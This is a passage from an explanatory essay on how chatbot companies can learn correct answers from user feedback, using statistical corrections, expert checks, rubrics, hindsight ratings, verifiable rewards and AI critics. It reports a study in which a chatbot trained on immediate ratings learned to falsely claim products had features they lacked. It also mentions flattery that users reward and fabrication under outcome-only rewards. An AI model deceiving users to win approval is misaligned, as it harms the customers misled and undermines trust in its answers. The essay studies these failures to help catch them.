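Another 2026 method, ImplicitRM, learns from behaviour such as copying, which gives the company positive signals but no clear negative ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden factors:

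$$\text{copy}=\text{preference}\times\text{action}$$

Each factor is 0 or 1, so users fall into four groups. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act.

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy |
| Dislikes the answer | Doesn't copy | Doesn't copy |

ImplicitRM uses one model to predict preference and another to predict action, both from the text of the prompt and answer. A user who copies an answer must be in the top left group. For a user who doesn't, the two models' predictions give the probability of being in each of the other three groups.

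Suppose the models predict an 80% chance that the user likes an answer and a 25% chance that they are inclined to act. The chance that they copy the answer is $0.8\times0.25$, or 20%. If they don't copy it, the chance that they liked it is $0.8\times0.75/0.8$, or 75%. The uncopied answer then counts as 75% of a positive example and 25% of a negative one. The method trains both models on these fractions, recalculates them, and repeats.

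Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss that users' true preferences would produce, if the group probabilities are right. But the data contain only the product of the preference and action rates, so a copy rate of 20% could come from 80% preference and 25% action, or from 25% preference and 80% action.

| Starting estimates | Chance that a user who didn't copy liked the answer | Preference after another round |
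|---|---|---|
| 80% preference, 25% action | 75% | $20\%+80\%\times75\%=80\%$ |
| 25% preference, 80% action | 6.25% | $20\%+80\%\times6.25\%=25\%$ |

Either pair of estimates reproduces itself. The design of the models and their starting values may favour one pair, but the copies don't.

Search engine researchers faced the same problem and partly solved it. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) assumes that users click a result when they notice it and it is relevant, and that noticing depends only on the result's position. If 40% of users click a page when it is ranked first and 10% click it when it is ranked fifth, users must notice the first position four times as often. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can recover relevance, up to a common scale, exactly when every two positions are linked, either by a page that has appeared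 in both or by a chain of such links through other positions.

They also show that the method fails if every result has its own distinct source of bias. One model can then score every result as relevant while the other attributes all the differences in clicks to bias. ImplicitRM comes close to this case because it predicts both action and preference from the same text. Simpler models can fail too. *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) gives an example in which an analyst knows every click probability exactly but still can't work out how relevant every document is.

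Some of this ambiguity is harmless. People copy code more often than small talk, but a chatbot only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. If users are equally inclined to act on all of those answers, the raw copy rate already ranks them correctly. The correction is needed when users are more inclined to act on one answer than another, whichever they prefer. In that case, the data can't show whether they acted because of that inclination or because they preferred the answer. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often left hearts as they ended a conversation, but the hearts alone would be equally consistent with users liking the goodbyes.

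Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated feedback. They took three existing datasets of answers scored for helpfulness, overall quality or harm (GPT-4 supplied the quality scores), divided the answers into good and bad, and hid some of the good labels. They then measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's predictions explain.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
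|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The simulation is good evidence that treating every uncopied answer as bad is a mistake, but much weaker evidence that the method can separate preference from action. All good answers in the simulation were equally likely to be copied, whereas real users act on some kinds of answer more often than others, which was the reason for modelling action in the first place. The simulation also had no false approvals, because bad answers were never copied.

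### Matching the people who ask

Even a perfect version of these methods would recover only what users prefer, and users can prefer a wrong answer. In the three-stage example, checkers were 10% of the people who asked but 25% of those who rated, because they rated three times as often. If the company can tell the two kinds of rater apart, inverse-propensity weighting counts each checker's rating a third as much as anyone else's, which restores checkers to 10% of the total weight. The company could instead count each checker's rating three times as much as anyone else's.

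| Weight on each checker's rating | Checkers' share | Approve right answers | Approve wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third (matches askers) | 10% | 81% | 73% | 8 points |
| One (raw ratings) | 25% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 20 points |
| Three | 50% | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

The first row correctly estimates what everyone who asked thought of the answers, but it is the worst row for learning which answers are right. When a confident tone also sways people who can't check, the correction even ranks the confident wrong answer above the plainly worded correct one.

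If checkers rated a third as often as everyone else, the same correction would help by widening the gap from under 3 points to 8. The company can't tell from the number of ratings which case it is in.

Weighting towards checkers is the better approach if correctness is the goal, but it requires a measure of competence, though not a perfect one. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the checkers among the raters and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Tripling the weight of the flagged ratings raises checkers' share of the total weight to 38% and brings the gap to about 31 points. But a classifier that judges users by their writing could easily miss a pharmacist who types "warfarin ibuprofen ok?". It would also have to judge competence on each subject separately.

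Giving more weight to ratings from users who can check an answer doesn't help if none of those users ask the question. Pharmacists, for example, rarely need to ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so there may be no ratings from them to weight. If two users who can check the answer have rated it, along with thousands who can't, the company can weight those two ratings heavily, but the score then depends on whether those two people were paying attention.

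### Inferring competence from agreement

A company can also try to work out who is competent from the ratings themselves. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse of crowdsourcing, where several people label the same items. It gives each rater their own error rates and assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one rater's errors are independent of another's. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people's facial expressions, sets out the procedure:

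1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from everyone's votes.
2. Compare each rater's votes with those labels to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

In the third step, a thumbs up from a given rater adds

$$\log\frac{P(\text{up}\mid\text{right answer})}{P(\text{up}\mid\text{wrong answer})}$$

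to the log odds that the answer is right. For a checker who approves of 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, this is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. For someone who approves of 80% of both, it is $\log 1$, which is zero. So if the model had the true error rates, it would ignore everyone who can't check and follow the checker, even if the checker were outnumbered nine to one.

Dawid-Skene can work well when many raters are competent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels for each item. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7% of the true labels, and majority voting recovered 85.4%. In a second simulation, two adversarial annotators, who did worse than chance, replaced two of the mediocre ones, and errors depended on the true category. Dawid-Skene then recovered 88.1% and majority voting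 79.4%.

But the model has to learn the error rates from agreement among raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose nine people who can't check and one checker vote on each answer, and an answer wins if it gets at least six of the ten votes. A wrong answer wins if at least six of the nine approve it, which happens 91.4% of the time, or if exactly five approve it and the checker wrongly approves it too, which adds 0.7%. The total is about 92%, compared with about 97% for a right answer.

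If half the answers are wrong and the procedure starts from these majority votes, the checker agrees with the majority on only about 53% of answers, while each of the other raters agrees with it on about 80%. The checker therefore appears to be the least reliable rater, despite being the most competent.

Later rounds can sometimes correct this. If the nine approve randomly and independently, their votes contain no consistent pattern. If there were several checkers, they would agree with one another more often than expected by chance, and the model could use that agreement to identify them. It cannot identify a single checker this way because there is no other checker to compare with.

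Shared errors are harder to correct. Suppose all nine raters who can't check the answers are more likely to approve confident ones, and that tone is unrelated to correctness. Those nine will agree with one another slightly more often than chance, while the checker's votes won't follow tone at all. Tone is then the only pattern in the ten people's votes. With enough votes, the model would label confident answers right and plain ones wrong, and treat the checker as someone who votes at random. More data would only raise the probability it assigns to those labels. Three or four checkers could produce a stronger pattern than the other raters' mild preference for confident answers, but not necessarily a stronger one than a misconception most people hold.

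The model must also assume which of its two groups of answers is correct, because the votes fit equally well if every label is reversed. *Snorkel* (2017) cites an error bound for Dawid-Skene that assumes raters are correct more than half the time on average. That assumption is usually safe for paid workers who label pictures of cats. But if wrong answers about medicines sound more reassuring than right ones, and people who can't check them approve 89% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, the average accuracy of the ten raters falls to just under 50%.

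Chatbot logs are also a poor fit for the method because it needs several people to vote on the same item and each person to vote on many items, whereas usually only one user sees a given answer. The company could group similar answers, but "safe together at normal doses" and "not safe together at normal doses" could easily end up in the same group. If experts had already checked a set of answers, the company could use it to measure raters' competence directly, but only for users who had rated enough of those answers.

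## Which other feedback can catch the errors users miss?

Statistical corrections of users' ratings need outside information about which answers are right. That information can come from experts, what happens after the chat, automatic tests or AI systems that check answers.

| Feedback | Errors it can catch | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts check a random sample | Any that an expert notices | High for each answer | Rare errors |
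| Experts write scoring criteria | Those the expert foresaw | High for each question | Unforeseen errors |
| Users rate again later | Those with visible results | Low, but slow | Hidden or uncommon harm |
| Automatic tests | Those that change a test result | Low once the tests exist | Questions without a test |
| AI critics | Those the critic can recognise | Low | Errors the critic shares |

### Expert checks on a random sample

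A company could pick conversations at random and pay experts to check the answers. A pharmacist who sees the warfarin answer will probably spot the mistake, even if the user liked the answer. The company also decides which answers the experts see, so it knows exactly how likely each answer was to be chosen.

Survey statisticians use a more efficient version called two-phase sampling. In the first phase, the company records easily collected information about every answer, such as its topic and any rating. In the second, it uses this information to decide how many answers of each kind the experts should check. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 answers are about medicines and the experts have time to check 1,000. A simple random sample would include only about 50 of the medicine answers, so the company instead picks 500 about medicines and 500 about other topics.

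| Topic | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | Each check counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 500 | 25 | 190 |

The weighted total is $100\times10+25\times190=5{,}750$ wrong answers, or 5.75%, although 12.5% of the checked answers were wrong. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, but here the company set the propensities itself.

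Users' ratings can still contribute to the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few reliable labels with many unreliable predictions. To estimate the share of correct answers, a company can use

$$\bar C_{\text{checked}}+\lambda\left(\bar G_{\text{all}}-\bar G_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

where $\bar C_{\text{checked}}$ is the share of checked answers that the experts found correct, $\bar G_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar G_{\text{checked}}$ are users' approval rates for all answers and for the checked ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much the ratings count. If users liked the checked answers more than answers in general, the sample was probably slightly better than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, note that survey statisticians have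 long used closely related estimators. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average however poor the ratings are, as long as the experts' sample is random.

Poor ratings don't help much, though. In the running example, 10% of users can check the answers, and users approve of 81% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. If 30% of answers are wrong and every user rates, overall approval is 78.6%, and the correlation between approval and correctness is

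$$\rho=\frac{0.7\times0.3\times(0.81-0.73)}{\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}\times\sqrt{0.786\times0.214}}\approx0.09$$

With the best choice of $\lambda$ and unlimited ratings, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, or about 0.8%. The company could get the same precision from 992 expert checks with the ratings as from 1,000 without them.

The best $\lambda$ in this example is about 0.1. The original method sets it to 1, which would increase the variance by about 64%. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data, but making that choice also requires expert labels. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data which implies that a correlation of 0.09 helps only when there are more than about 125 expert labels.

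*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a similar rule for comparing two systems. The share of human labels that a cheap score saves is roughly the square of its correlation with the human scores, where both are taken as differences between the two systems. Because the correlation is squared, its sign doesn't matter. Users who reliably preferred wrong answers would be as useful for this purpose as users who reliably preferred right ones, since a few expert labels would be enough to show which way to read their ratings.

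An AI system could cheaply score the answers instead. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people had voted for. Its predictions matched the votes 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which would reduce the number of labels needed by about 3%. Correctness may be easier to predict than people's votes, at least on subjects the AI system handles well.

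The answers that experts check must be chosen at random within each group. Song and colleagues found that when labels are missing not at random, every method they tried gave biased estimates, including one that used only the labels. A company that sent its experts only the answers users had complained about would have this problem.

Rare errors are also hard to find with random checks. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of including no such mistakes. Random checks therefore work well for measuring how often a chatbot is wrong, but using them to teach a reward model about thousands of drug interactions is expensive.

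### Writing down what a good answer contains

Experts can apply their knowledge to more answers by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that anyone can use for scoring. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. A rubric for the warfarin question might give 10 points for warning about bleeding and 5 for suggesting a call to a pharmacist, and subtract 10 for calling the combination safe.

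A physician has to write a rubric only once, and a cheaper grader can then apply it to any number of answers, because someone who knows no pharmacology can still see whether an answer warns about bleeding. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

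A rubric can miss errors that its author didn't foresee. If the chatbot gives the right warning about ibuprofen but then recommends another drug that also interacts with warfarin, it may keep all its points. HealthBench also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so an answer with a serious omission can still score well. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, instead requires answers to meet multiple criteria at once. It has 1,004 cases addressed to lay people and 1,496 addressed to professionals.

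HealthBench scores don't measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations were generated synthetically or came from people trying to trip up the models, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* describes the successor, HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations written by physicians. But a patient asking about ibuprofen may not mention warfarin, which a physician writing the same question would know to include.

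OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that their comments become rubrics and other evaluation criteria. This is a serious effort to catch errors that users' ratings miss. The number of reviewed responses is small compared with the billions of health messages ChatGPT handles each week, but a random sample of that size would be more than enough to measure the error rate. OpenAI says the examples reflect real use, which does not necessarily mean they are a random sample.

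In the same project, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared these with the models' answers. The reviewers rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users in May 2026, above those the physicians wrote. So on typical health questions, the model's remaining errors may be ones that many doctors would also make or miss.

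### When experts disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 186 physicians' 60,896 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If each case had a correct judgment, and physicians erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 13% of the time and a majority of three about 5% of the time. Adding physicians wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

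Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. No physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate real differences of opinion from lapses of attention.

Missing information seems to matter more than medical uncertainty. Other physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

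| Uncertainty in the prompt | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they suggest an easy improvement, which is to tell reviewers more about the user's situation.

Checklists help more with some errors than with others. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, eight of the ten scientists found fabricated citation details with the checklist. It didn't help them find more misreadings of their papers, which all ten had already noticed without it.

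### Asking users again when they know the result

Some users who can't judge an answer today will be able to judge it next week. A company could ask the person with the dripping tap whether it still drips. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested how much difference such hindsight makes.

Researchers built a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and chose the better of two conversations, either right after deciding whether to buy or after a simulation had revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on each kind of feedback. With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true benefit fell. The chatbot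 learned, for example, to claim that televisions without 8K resolution had it.

Then 200 people tried the two versions of the chatbot. They rated it after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The true benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

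| Feedback used in training | Rating before the result (1–5) | Rating after the result (1–5) | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

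Simulating results is much faster than waiting for real ones, and Liang and colleagues show that it can work even if the simulator makes mistakes. The simulator doesn't see the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the customer too optimistic. In the shop, though, the simulator only has to establish whether a television has 8K resolution. To simulate the warfarin user's next few days, it would have to know that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. If it didn't, it would describe a patient whose back felt better, and the user would approve of the dangerous advice even more confidently.

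Real results have a similar problem when the harm is uncommon. Suppose that 1 in 200 warfarin users who take ibuprofen for a few days have a noticeable bleed, compared with 1 in 400 of those who don't. (These numbers are invented.) Then 99.5% of the people who followed the wrong advice would have no bleed to report. The company would need more than 9,000 replies from each group to detect the difference reliably, and the people in hospital might be the least likely to reply.

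Follow-up questions are most useful for advice that usually works or fails within days, such as recipes, repairs and travel plans. They help less when the result comes much later, or when users can't tell what caused it.

Companies can also track whether users come back or remain satisfied over months. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Tracking this could catch flattery that becomes tiresome, or a chatbot whose code keeps breaking. But a user may leave after hundreds of answers, so the company can learn little from the departure about which were wrong, and users have no reason to leave over errors they never discover.

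Using retention as feedback can reward the faults it is meant to correct. In the experiment on personal disputes, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side.

### Answers that a program can test

For some tasks, a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, and code is rewarded for passing tests. An answer's tone can't raise its score, and a program can check another million answers with little extra effort. But the tests have to be thorough, unlike the two easy ones in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

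Most questions that users can't check have no such test, so the value of this training depends largely on whether it carries over to them. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reported encouraging results. Models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, whereas models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at tasks that didn't involve reasoning.

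Newer results are more mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. On 240 questions, Qwen used 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards, based on equal numbers of answers. In an idealised version of their theory, training on mathematics eliminates some strategies and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged.

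Suppose a model answers a type of medical question by recalling documented cases 50% of the time, by reasoning from general principles 30% of the time, and by saying that it isn't sure 20% of the time. Reasoning from general principles can be excellent for algebra but poor for questions about drugs, so suppose only recalling cases and admitting uncertainty are sound here. The model then uses a sound strategy 70% of the time. If training eliminates "I'm not sure" and leaves the other two in the same proportion, this falls to $50/80$, or 62.5%. If only reasoning from general principles survives, it falls to zero.

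In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly compared checkable rewards with a reward model learned from human preferences. They trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time. The table gives scores on MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests).

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval 2 |
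|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Known answers | 79.8 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | Known answers | 77.6 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training with checkable rewards improved scores in mathematics and on open-ended answers, but not in science. Training on chat with the reward model did about as well in mathematics, even though the reward model was never given a correct solution. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already contain information about correctness. This fits the WildReward results and is encouraging for training on preferences. But AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether open-ended answers are true, and the science test is so small that a difference of a few points could be chance.

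Checkable rewards can also make a model less willing to admit ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary training of this kind could cut refusals to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%. After this training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters refused only 1% of unanswerable factual questions.

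They then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key number, and rewarded the model for saying it didn't know. Refusals on the factual questions rose to 94%, even though all the training problems were mathematical. The change had much less effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training this way also reduced accuracy in mathematics, usually by a few percentage points or less but by up to ten on one small test. All the answerable test questions were mathematical too, so it is unclear whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

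Other work also found that errors depend on how a model is trained. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models fabricated more statements in their reasoning after training that rewarded only final results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models trained only by reinforcement learning, or only by imitation, could make more factual errors, and recommends combining the two.

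Developers can also try to turn open questions into checkable ones. The many-subject prompts in the table came with reference answers, and a question about a drug interaction could have one too. A program that checks answers against a reference is only as reliable as whoever supplied it. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has a model choose between two answers, one of which the dataset marks as preferred. A program can check whether the model picked the preferred answer, but if the preference came from users, it may be checking whether the model agrees with users who approved a wrong answer.

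### AI critics

AI critics can read every answer, which no group of pharmacists could do. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that help people find bugs in code. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes AI judges that read an answer and fixed background material from newer ones that reach a verdict through explicit checking steps. One of the newer judges could look up ibuprofen in a drug reference before deciding whether the advice was safe.

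Looking things up matters because a critic may share the false beliefs of the model it judges. Suppose half of a chatbot's wrong answers are slips, where it has the right information but fails to use it, and half come from false beliefs. If a second copy of the model catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the false beliefs, it catches 45% of the errors. Running it repeatedly may eventually catch every slip, but if it misses the same false beliefs each time, it will never catch more than 55% of the errors. A critic with a reliable source could do better, even if it were otherwise the same model.

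Using a different company's model as the critic may not solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI judges from different model families erred in the same directions. It calls this evidence suggestive, and its own experiments used only one family. A direct test would count how often each critic misses expert-confirmed errors made by its own family and by others.

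*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that many developers treat AI judges' verdicts as the truth, and proposes building the judges' error rates into the estimate. In the simplest case, if a judge passes 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 78.5% of all answers, the share that is right must be

$$\frac{0.785-0.40}{0.95-0.40}=70\%$$

A company needs expert labels to learn the first two numbers. As with users' ratings, the company can then correct the average but can't tell which of the passed answers are wrong.

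OpenAI already runs automatic monitors on ChatGPT's health conversations. In June 2026 it reported that the share of responses flagged for a factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. This probably reflects real improvement, since physicians also found fewer faults in the newer model. But errors the monitors can't detect were missing from both the earlier and later counts. Research on AI judges can have the same weakness. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies what such judges need to see, used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint identified the marked error, and no person audited those decisions.

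A company can also show the critique to the user before asking for a rating. This helps if the critique is easier to check than the answer. A user can easily check "The leaflet in your warfarin packet says not to take ibuprofen" by reading the leaflet, but would find it harder to check an argument about how the two drugs affect platelets. Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. That may well be true if one debater can quote the leaflet. If both sides rely on technical arguments, the user may choose the more persuasive debater, and training on those choices could make the systems more persuasive.

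Checking sources is probably the most promising form of help, because it uses information from outside the model and gives people something to inspect. A program that opens every cited page can catch many of the irrelevant citations that voters in Search Arena rewarded. It won't catch errors in the source, or an answer that cites a page accurately but omits a warning further down the page.

### What users judge best

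Users know what they meant to ask, whether they understood the reply and whether its tone suited them. An expert reviewer, such as a pharmacist, can only guess at these things. One proposal is therefore to use users' ratings only for these qualities and to judge correctness by other means. Meta's team took a step in this direction by recommending that factuality be checked separately from heart reactions.

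In the earlier example, users gave the confident wrong answer 82% approval and the plain right answer 81%. If a separate check were always right, a bonus for passing it worth just over one percentage point of approval would put the right answer ahead. If the check passed 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a bonus of about two points would be enough, provided its mistakes were unrelated to tone. If the check were also more likely to pass confident answers, a larger bonus might widen the wrong answer's lead.

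Yin and colleagues used known answers to reward mathematics responses and a reward model to reward chat responses. Compared with using the reward model for both, this raised the mathematics score (MATH500) from 78.6 to 81.0 but lowered the chat score (AlpacaEval) from 54.0 to 46.5, perhaps because the two rewards were on different scales.

The main objection is that correctness can't be cleanly separated from tone, clarity and what the user wanted. "These are safe together" and "these are probably safe together" differ in tone, but they also make different claims. If users' ratings control the tone, training can remove the "probably", which would have told readers how far to trust the answer. Training on ratings of clarity can likewise remove an exception that applies to one reader in fifty. Users also may not be able to judge these qualities separately. The physics students who liked an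 answer's language also tended to rate it as more accurate.

Experts sometimes need information from the user to judge whether an answer is correct. "Yes, at normal doses" is a reasonable answer to most people who ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. It is unsafe for someone who takes warfarin, but a pharmacist reviewing the answer would have no reason to object unless the user had mentioned the drug.
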